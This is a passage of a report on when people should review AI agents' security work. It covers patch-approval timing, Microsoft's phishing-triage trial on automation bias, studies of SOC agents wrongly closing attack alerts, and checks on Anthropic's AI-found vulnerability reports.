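| CrowdStrike | Exploitation it observed of flaws with a public proof of concept | Release of the proof of concept | 88% within 48 hours |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Exploited flaws, 2025–2026 | Disclosure | Median 0 days |
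| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws with exploitation evidence dated after disclosure | Disclosure | Median 298 days |

Much of the gap between the medians of 0, 80 and 298 days comes from how each group selects flaws and dates the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that most exploitation dates in their data were the dates on which a catalog listed the flaw, so an attack may have started months earlier. Their 298-day median excludes the 1,041 dates, out of 3,756, that fell on days when someone had loaded a backlog into a catalog. It also excludes flaws with evidence of exploitation before disclosure. Including those flaws would have lowered the median.

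News reports sometimes get the denominator wrong. In November 2026, CrowdStrike published an updated figure of 91%. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, correctly reported it as a share of exploited vulnerabilities that had a public proof of concept. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, wrote that attackers exploited 91% of all vulnerabilities with a public proof of concept within 48 hours. A team that believed Lagonsin's version would treat almost every published proof of concept as an emergency.

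### Is exploitation growing as fast as discovery?

Vulnerability researchers, many now using AI, are finding far more flaws than before. Garrity reports that the number of published CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If attackers kept pace, each new flaw would be as dangerous as before, and the increase would be a strong argument for removing approval steps.

So far, the evidence from VulnCheck points the other way. Early exploitation has stayed flat. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days of publication, in line with Garrity's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The total number of newly exploited flaws rose by about 15%, from the 432 counted in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* for the first half of 2025 to 495 a year later. The podcast Open Source Security therefore slightly overstated Garrity's findings when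 it said that the number of exploited vulnerabilities "isn't growing year over year".

Early exploitation matters most here, because approval usually delays a patch by hours or days. The number of early attacks has stayed flat while the number of CVEs has grown considerably, so the average new CVE is less likely to be attacked while its patch waits. The same seems to be true of flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 in Garrity's data, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate.

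The need to act quickly also appears to be growing. In Garrity's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. On the podcast, he said attackers were probably moving faster but defenders might also be detecting attacks sooner. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. CrowdSec reports that, among the new CVEs it tracks, the share exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The 67% represents only 42 flaws, and it could partly reflect better choices about which flaws to track.

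These findings are compatible if attackers are focusing on fairly few severe, exposed flaws and reaching them sooner. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication, so the counts for 2026 will rise. For now, the growth in discovery is lengthening review queues more than it is raising the danger of the typical flaw. Rushing every patch through risks installing bad patches for flaws that attackers will probably ignore, but reviewing them all in order of arrival may leave the few urgent ones waiting behind hundreds of others.

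### Estimating the risk for a particular system

A team can estimate *h* roughly by combining separate guesses. Suppose a new CVE affects a company's web server. The team assumes a 5% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw widely. It uses CrowdSec's 63% as the chance that wide exploitation, if it happens, starts within a week, and assumes that attackers would hit one in ten exposed servers in that week. Multiplying these three figures and dividing by the 168 hours in a week gives an *h* of about 0.00002 an hour. With the other numbers from the patch example, requiring approval is worthwhile if it takes less than about 12 hours.

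Then the team learns that attacks are under way. The 5% and the 63% no longer apply, the hourly chance rises to about 0.0006, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to 23 minutes. This limit changed even though the patch and the reviewer did not, so an approval gate needs a way to change its deadline, or open automatically, when new information arrives.

CVE statistics are a weaker guide to flaws in a company's own code, such as the one in the invoice service, because those flaws are unpublished and an outsider must first find them. The statistics are an even weaker guide to an attack already in progress. CrowdStrike describes a case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, so a ten-minute review would have come too late.

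Teams that don't want to estimate probabilities can borrow the deadlines that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, set for federal agencies in June 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reduces the choice of deadline to four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can strangers reach the system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Does the attack give them total control of the software or access to all the information on the system?

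The agency has three days to fix a flaw on the list if at least two of the other answers are yes, and 14 days otherwise. For a flaw that is not on the list, it has three days only if all the other answers are yes, and 14 days if the system is exposed and one more answer is yes. It has 60 days if exposure is the only yes, or if attackers can automate the attack but can't reach the system from a public network. The remaining flaws can wait for the next major upgrade.

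A one-day wait for approval uses a third of a three-day deadline but less than 2% of a 60-day one. Meeting either deadline doesn't make the wait safe, because more than a third of the exploited flaws CrowdSec tracked came under attack within a day.

Approval is often a small part of the total delay. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch known exploited vulnerabilities. Cutting a day of approval from a process that long would make little difference. The rule counts only the hours that approval adds. If a patch finished on Monday has to wait for Thursday's maintenance window, an engineer who approves it on Wednesday has not delayed it.

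## Reviewing the machine's verdicts on alerts

An agent that investigates an alert normally finishes by escalating it or closing it as harmless. A team can require a person to approve either decision, but the two need different checks. An escalation includes a specific claim, for example that a link in an email leads to a fake sign-in page, which the reviewer can check against the evidence. A closure rests mainly on what the agent did not find. To check it properly, the reviewer has to think of places where the agent didn't look, which can take as long as a fresh investigation.

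Mistakes also have different consequences. Someone may lose access to an account when a reviewer approves a false alarm, and that person will probably complain. If the reviewer approves closing an alert about a real attack, the attack continues and the team may never learn that it had a warning.

In the university SOC described earlier, analysts mostly corrected the agent by making its assessments less severe. Banstola and colleagues found seven tickets on which the agent and the analyst disagreed outright, and in all seven the agent had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one, the agent made a clear mistake by reporting a known malware sample as if it had been on the computer, when the alert's reference material had merely linked to it. Five others depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation against a suspicious traffic pattern. Analysts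 deleted the agent's recommended action on 34 of the 108 tickets but never added or strengthened one. They changed none of the agent's 38 benign verdicts to malicious. Those verdicts may all have been right, or the analysts may have missed something.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

A Microsoft trial tested both kinds of review with planted errors. Its agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes how 167 outside security analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

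- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had called malicious first. Each email carried the agent's verdict, and analysts could open a short explanation.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

For each email, analysts could open screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of attachments. They could not go back and change an answer. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one.

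The emails came from 93 real reports by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono tested whether analysts would catch errors by reversing its verdicts on ten malicious and five harmless emails. He gave each reversed verdict a plausible explanation to match. Every queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally. The Aware group knew roughly how often each kind of verdict was right.

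Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The control group read every email, but for the Aware group Bono counted only those the agent had flagged, because the product closes the others without showing them to anyone. For the 6.5 figure, Bono also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of emails are malicious. If precision and recall are both 80% and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails that the agent called harmless, and only 17% to its verdicts and explanations. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether a team can safely leave those emails unread.

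Some analysts in the trial read the agent's verdicts, so Bono could measure how a verdict affected their judgment. The control group never saw a verdict, so its figures show how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent on their own.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Same answer, Aware group | Same answer, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
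| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Such omission errors are a form of automation bias. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small enough to be chance. The Aware group spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. Bono concludes that these analysts were not accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them.

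That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Each analyst saw only one false alarm, from a pool of five emails, so a true difference of 20 percentage points would not be surprising. The control group got nearly half of these emails wrong, which suggests that the emails looked like phishing. Even if the agent's verdict had no influence, reviewers failed to correct more than half of its false alarms.

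The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap between 46% and 17%. In the Aware group's queue, the planted miss came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the control group's queue it could appear anywhere. A long run of harmless emails may have made analysts less suspicious. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown by type of error omits that group.

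Other limits apply to the whole trial. Microsoft was testing its own product. Only 11 emails were malicious, so a few unusual ones could have swayed the results. The queue took less than an hour, so the trial cannot show how people review after months of mostly correct verdicts. Bono removed 13 responses that scored under 40%, but a real team may not be able to remove its weakest reviewers.

### Whether to close harmless verdicts unseen

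Bono argues that people should not review the emails that the agent calls harmless, because they usually agree with the agent, so the review takes time and adds little protection. But the control group, which did not see the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the attacks in these emails. An alternative is therefore to keep the review and hide the verdict.

If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks and 24 are false alarms. The 880 emails it marks harmless include the other 24 attacks. The next table applies the error rates and reading times from the trial to five ways of dividing the work. Bono's paper labels the reading times as seconds, but analysts could not have read 25 emails in under a minute, so the table treats them as minutes.

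| Who reviews what | Attacks caught, of 120 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the agent's verdicts stand | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| People review only the flagged emails | 84 | 13 | 5 |
| People also review the harmless pile, with the verdict shown | 97 | 133 | 32 |
| People also review the harmless pile, with the verdict hidden | 104 | 313 | 40 |
| People read everything without an agent | 95–99 | 311 | 39 |

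When reviewers see the machine's verdicts, rechecking the alerts it marked harmless finds about 13 of the 24 missed attacks. The review takes about 26 hours and adds about 120 false alarms, or nine for each attack found. When the verdicts are hidden, reviewers find about 20 of the missed attacks, but the review takes 35 hours and adds about 300 false alarms.

Whether either kind of review is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Ignoring reading time, review with the verdict shown is worthwhile if a miss is more than about nine times as bad. Hiding the verdict catches seven more attacks but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad. The trial's scoring gave a malicious email only four times the weight of a harmless one, and Bono's advice is right on that scale.

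Analysts' time makes review even harder to justify. If each false alarm takes another ten minutes to sort out, reviewing with the verdict shown takes about 46 hours to find 13 missed attacks, or roughly three and a half hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is worthwhile if a missed phishing email costs more than about $360 on average. A crude scam that one employee has already recognized and reported may well cost less, but a convincing fake sign-in page that also reached the finance department could cost far more. A team could therefore close most alerts judged harmless without human review, but still have people read the emails sent to staff who can move money or change other people's access.

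The agent's accuracy matters as much as the cost of a miss. If the agent performed as well as it did on the 93 original emails, the harmless pile would contain no attacks and reading it would be wasted effort. The analysts in the trial knew that some emails would be malicious, and a fifth were. In the example, attacks make up less than 3% of the harmless pile, so people might look less closely and find fewer than 13 attacks.

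In the first two rows of the table, people who check the flagged emails remove 11 of the 24 false alarms, but they also reject about 12 of the 96 real attacks. With these error rates, approval makes sense only if a false alarm does at least as much harm as a missed attack. That could be true if a "malicious" verdict automatically disabled the sender's account, but not if it only moved an email out of an inbox. Reviewers would overrule the agent on about 23 flagged emails, half of them real attacks, and as a safeguard a colleague could reread all 23 in about an hour.

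Closing the alerts the machine judges harmless without human review may also reduce protection more than Bono suggests. Bono asked whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, for example within three percentage points. With the planted errors, average recall was 70% for the Aware group, counting only flagged emails, and 79% for the control group. Adjusting for experience reduced the difference to four points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the gain in productivity does not reduce protection. But a trial of this size cannot rule out a loss of several points, and the example does show a loss, with 84 attacks caught compared with at least 95.

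### Other experiments with human reviewers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran a randomized trial with 148 participants in July and August 2025 (*SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 2025). Participants investigated an alert about a cloud storage folder and another about failed logins, either by hand or with an AI agent from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI is a member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content. Participants with the agent reached the right conclusion 97% of the time on the storage alert, compared with 68% for the manual group. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants with the agent were also 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert.

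Accuracy in this trial meant deciding correctly whether the case needed further action. The Alliance also scored each answer for completeness against seven steps that experts considered essential. The completeness score fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the assisted group from the storage alert to the login alert. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but two cases are too few to rule out that the second was harder.

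These results support giving analysts an agent's report on an escalated alert. They don't cover closures, because the trial used alerts where "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the full report as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The Alliance's summaries also give no separate results for when the agent was wrong. If the agent's reports were mostly right, analysts could have raised their scores by copying them. The news article gives higher accuracy for the manual group, 86% and 81%, but those figures are inconsistent with the gain of 22 to 29 points that the Alliance reports.

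Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, looked for signs that people follow bad advice on difficult questions. They gave the same six security tasks to 11 master's students working unaided and 10 who could use any language model they liked. The models helped with easy tasks, such as recognizing a legitimate email, which 88% of the assisted students did, compared with 18% of the others. The assisted group did worse on one of the hardest questions, where several students chose the wrong defense against a threat. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent but unsuitable advice can mislead people on such questions. That may be true, but the assisted students sometimes answered without consulting a model, and the published results don't include the models' answers.

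The study is more useful as a warning about second opinions. In another task, students matched four kinds of defense to four kinds of threat. All the assisted students gave the same answer for two of the defenses, while no answer got much more than half of the unaided group's votes. Two reviewers who consult the same model, or read the same agent's report, may well make the same mistake.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested different styles of AI explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students as they sorted simulated alerts. They worked fastest when the AI gave its reasons in a few plain sentences, but novices sometimes accepted those reasons uncritically. Everyone had advice from the AI, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

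Research outside security offers some support for hiding the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models rely on security tools, cites evidence that people depend less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. An analyst could record a judgment first and then see the agent's. In the phishing example, people would then catch some of the attacks they miss when they see the verdict, and the agent's explanation might help them drop some of the false alarms. Nobody has yet tested that combination in a trial like Microsoft's.

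### Why agents close alerts about real attacks

Human review matters less if the agent wrongly closes few alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH to find where such errors come from. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a working log-search system. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence and decided whether to escalate. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from an attack.

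Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, using the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, for each. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 52% |
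| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 70% |

The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts, even though Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert. The five designs also missed different alerts. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the designs did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

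Many of the errors followed searches that returned nothing. When none of its searches found any records, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. An empty result shows only that nothing matched the query, which may have covered the wrong time window or been too specific. In a later test, an attacker's scanner had requested a long series of web addresses, but the agent searched only for the address named in the alert. It found just the original alert, which looked like an isolated failed request.

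Closing an alert after an empty search is often correct because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of those closures were right. The other 211 alerts, or 18%, came from the attack. Attack alerts made up almost exactly the same share of the whole sample, so the empty searches gave the agents no information about whether an alert was harmless.

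As a simple rule, a SOC could send a person every closure for which all searches came back empty. In ALERT-BENCH, this would have caught about a third of the wrongly closed attack alerts, but it would also have added about 18% of all alerts to the human queue, more than any of the five designs escalated on its own. The rule therefore adds a lot of human work unless the agent can first try a broader search.

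Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions when it checked its own work, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and made 132 correct decisions wrong. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations and raised more false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification often reversed decisions to escalate real attacks. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new records and had only reinterpreted its own notes.

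Four of the five agent designs found fewer useful records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though people may never look at a closed alert again.

### Requiring better evidence for a closure

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA that addresses these weaknesses by splitting the work between four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to look for.
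2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
3. After the Strategist commits to a verdict, the Adversary, a separate model instance, looks for contradictions or missing evidence. It sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
4. The Judge, also a model, decides or asks for another round of searches. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack, and it may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough.

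In one case, the Strategist saw seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes and concluded that a script was using stolen credentials. The Adversary replied that all seven came from the same internal address, with no failed attempts, which fits a mail program that keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA wrongly closed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack. It wrongly escalated 12 harmless alerts, about 1.2% of all the harmless ones, so people would have had little unnecessary work. Where real attacks are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example, the same rate would produce far more false alarms than real attacks. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

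The reduction in missed attacks probably did not come from the independent challenge, the novel part of the design. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly canceling a false alarm, so it never kept open an attack alert that the Strategist wanted to close. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. Adding the challenge and the Judge cut false alarms from five to one, a difference too small to be conclusive, and used more than five times as much text. Removing only the Adversary made no significant difference.

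The improvement in recall seems to come mostly from better searching. AIDA got an empty search result in only ten of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the common designs. Tsegai and colleagues had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network, which may have helped it search for the right things there.

The sample was also easier to classify than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, when an attacker probes a website for weak points. Only two came from the attacker gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them. On a second simulated network with more varied attacks,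 AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

Counting alerts also exaggerates the danger of a miss. One scan can set off more than a hundred alerts, and a team that sees any of them can discover the scan. So the 40% miss rate of the best common design doesn't mean 40% of attacks would go unnoticed. A miss is much more serious when an attack produces only one or two alerts.

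The most useful part of AIDA for human reviewers may be the evidence it requires to close an alert. A reviewer can quickly check a claim such as "this address belongs to the company's backup server", but can do little with "no suspicious activity found". AIDA's record also shows which searches found nothing, so a reviewer can see where to look further. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts catch more errors with this record.

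### Closing only the clearest cases

Microsoft's agent and the ALERT-BENCH designs must judge every item. An automated system can instead close the alerts that are most clearly harmless and leave the rest to people. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a system at Sophos, which runs security monitoring for other organizations.

AACT learns from how Sophos's analysts have treated similar alerts, and estimates the chance that they would open an investigation into a new one. It bases this estimate mainly on how often analysts recently investigated the same type of alert, at the same customer and across all customers, and on how they judged other alerts involving the same user or computer. It doesn't use a language model or investigate anything itself. If the estimate falls below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before anyone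 sees it. The other alerts go to analysts in order of priority.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many alerts the system misses. In tests on past data, a version with its threshold at an estimate of 50% missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. When the threshold was set to close only the least suspicious third of alerts, it missed 1.5%. These tests left out alerts that the live system had already closed, which were probably the easiest.

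In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues sent a sample of the closed alerts to analysts and estimate from it that AACT wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation, or less than one per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident set off other alerts that AACT passed on to people.

This is stronger evidence for automatic closure than a short trial, because it comes from months of real work. Its weakness is that analysts' decisions serve as the correct answers. If analysts regularly dismiss a certain kind of attack, AACT learns to close those alerts, and the people who check the sample may confirm the closures. AACT missed two incidents entirely, and both came from alerts that analysts had mislabeled.

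Sophos also shows analysts AACT's threat score for an alert. Microsoft's results suggest that a low score could make analysts miss attacks they would have noticed without it, so those who check the sampled closures should not see the score until they have decided. If they see it earlier, it could influence the labels from which the system learns and make the measured error rate lower than the true one.

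## Checking vulnerability reports before they reach the people who must fix them

A team that mishandles an alert mostly harms its own organization, but when it reports a flaw in someone else's software, its mistakes waste the time of the maintainers, who have to judge the report and release any fix.

Most finders follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, give them time to release a patch and publish the details afterwards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Secrecy gives users time to protect themselves before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline presses maintainers to act.

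Maintainers can't safely ignore a report that might be true. To rule out a convincing false report, they may have to install the affected version, run the sender's test and read the code. Elastic's engineers need up to an hour for a typical report. If the sender doesn't check its findings, this work falls to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Having someone on the sender's side approve each report before it is sent moves much of the work back to the sender.

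### What the approver has to establish

Suppose an agent finds that an image library crashes when opening a malformed file, and claims that an attacker could use the crash to take over a computer. The approver must answer five questions before the report goes out. One concerns the project's security boundary, the line between the threats the project promises to protect against and those it leaves to its users to handle.

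| Question | How to check | How the report could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Run the agent's test file on the current version | The crash happens only in the agent's own test program |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Trace how an outsider's file gets to the faulty code | Programs that use the library reject such files first |
| Is it new? | Search public reports, recent changes and earlier findings | The maintainers fixed it last week |
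| Does it cross the security boundary? | Read the project's documentation | The documentation tells programmers to check file sizes themselves |
| Is the severity right? | Work out what an attacker would gain, and under what conditions | The file can crash a program but can't take over the computer |

An outsider can usually answer the first question as well as a maintainer can. The others are harder because outsiders can't see other people's private reports, may not know how people use the library, and don't decide what the project promises. A careful reviewer can therefore confirm a flaw and still send a report that the maintainers reject.

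Good documentation makes that less likely. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that models rate everything as critical unless they have explicit guidance. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a Python cryptography project, greatly reduced false positives, and it recommends adding a file listing the documents that AI agents should consult. Maintainers write the file only once, and every sender's agent can use it.

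### Anthropic's open-source program

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, including Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. At first, Anthropic's own researchers checked every finding and wrote the patches by hand. As the findings multiplied, they brought in outside help, and six security firms now do the checking. A firm reproduces the flaw and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers.

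Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows the number of findings at each stage. The next table compares the counts for November 2, 2026 with those Anthropic published on May 22.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
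| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls a report "disclosed" once maintainers have received it, even if the public hasn't (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The two columns aren't perfectly comparable because the May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts include other Claude models. Anthropic also stopped counting many reports in November after finding that they duplicated its own earlier ones.

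On both dates, Anthropic called human triage and review the "rate limiting step". The counts partly support this. Between May and November, the models added about 91 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed about 27. In November, roughly 28,000 candidates had not been sent to a firm or directly to a maintainer. The firms would need almost three years to review them at their current pace, even if Claude found nothing more.

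But findings also pile up after review. Between May and November, the firms confirmed about 4,300 findings, while Anthropic sent out only about 1,400 reviewed reports. The gap between total confirmed findings and total reviewed reports grew from about 1,260 to 4,150. Some of these findings may never need a report because they are duplicates or flaws that a project has already fixed. Anthropic says it has yet to report many others because of limited capacity.

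The maintainers' queue has also grown. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,460, and the share that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described it as strange that so few of the flaws in the May figures had patches. Anthropic attributed this to many reports being recent, some projects fixing flaws without announcing it, and maintainers being overloaded. The share of reported flaws with a known patch has since doubled from 6% to 12%.

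### Reports that skip the independent check

Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed. But 63% of the reports in the November count went directly to maintainers. Anthropic says these reports did not go through "the same independent check" and may contain false positives.

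In May, Anthropic said it sent reports directly to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. It called the 1,129 direct reports "unvetted" and said it sent them without further assessment. By November, it had removed "at their request" from the dashboard label, and in the accompanying text it now lists such requests as only one of the cases in which it reports directly. It doesn't explain the others. Anthropic's staff may look at some of these reports before sending them, but it doesn't say so.

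Only one of the program's two routes therefore requires a person to confirm a report before the maintainer receives it, and the other, direct route carries more reports. On that route, the maintainer may be the first person to check whether the flaw exists. This can be sensible when the maintainer has agreed to it, because someone who knows the code may recognize a false alarm in minutes, and a real flaw reaches them without waiting for a firm to confirm it. But a maintainer who never agreed to receive raw findings is given the same work.

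The direct reports also tended to be less serious, at least in May, when Mythos Preview rated only 175 of the 1,129 as high or critical. Sending minor findings directly lets the firms concentrate on dangerous ones. But the 94.2% confirmation rate may not apply to the direct reports, because the firms reviewed a different selection of findings. If it did apply, about 190 of the 3,225 direct reports would be false positives.

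### VulnCheck's criticism

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with its disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the details of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed. A matching hash shows that Anthropic had the finding on record earlier, but not that the finding was correct.

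The ledger then covered 2,736 of 26,153 findings. It listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Most of the rest had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity questioned Anthropic's confirmation rate, which was then 91.4%. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence and benefits if customers believe raw lists of findings need expert interpretation. But his counts come from public data, so others can check them.

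Anthropic does not appear to have answered Garrity directly, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the disputed terms. An entry can count as withdrawn because Anthropic retracted the finding, because the finding duplicated a known issue, or because an edit to the details produced a new hash and a new entry. The 245 withdrawals are therefore not all false positives. The count of 202 fixes may also be too low, because the dashboard gave 421 at the time. Garrity noticed the mismatch but could not reconcile the figures.

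A more basic limitation is that the 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the first of the approver's five questions, whether the bug is real. Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it because it lies outside the project's security boundary or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of patches is a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

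Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He doesn't say how many findings this covers, and maintainers may prefer lower ratings because these make their software look better. But the outside firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. They rejected 165 as invalid and lowered the severity of another 493, about three times as many.

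These comparisons use the rating Claude gave when it first analyzed the flaw. On the reviewed route, an outside firm could correct that rating before the maintainers saw the report. On the direct route, no outside firm does this, so maintainers are more likely to receive an exaggerated rating.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. Findings become outdated while they wait for review, so an approver who checked for duplicates when a finding arrived should check again just before sending the report.

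### What curl's maintainers received

A scan of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, shows how these errors affect the people who receive the reports. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the scan, which covered about 178,000 lines of curl's code in May. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, did not have access to Mythos, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results.

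The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Members of curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which they rated as low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. According to the report, the AI had rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it. That check did not catch the mistakes about what curl's developers promise users.

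Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so most of the easier flaws had already been fixed. Stenberg also praised the report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs and found barely any false positives among them.

A larger batch followed in November, after curl joined Anthropic's service for regularly scanning open-source projects. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. The other 4 were either not bugs or wrong.

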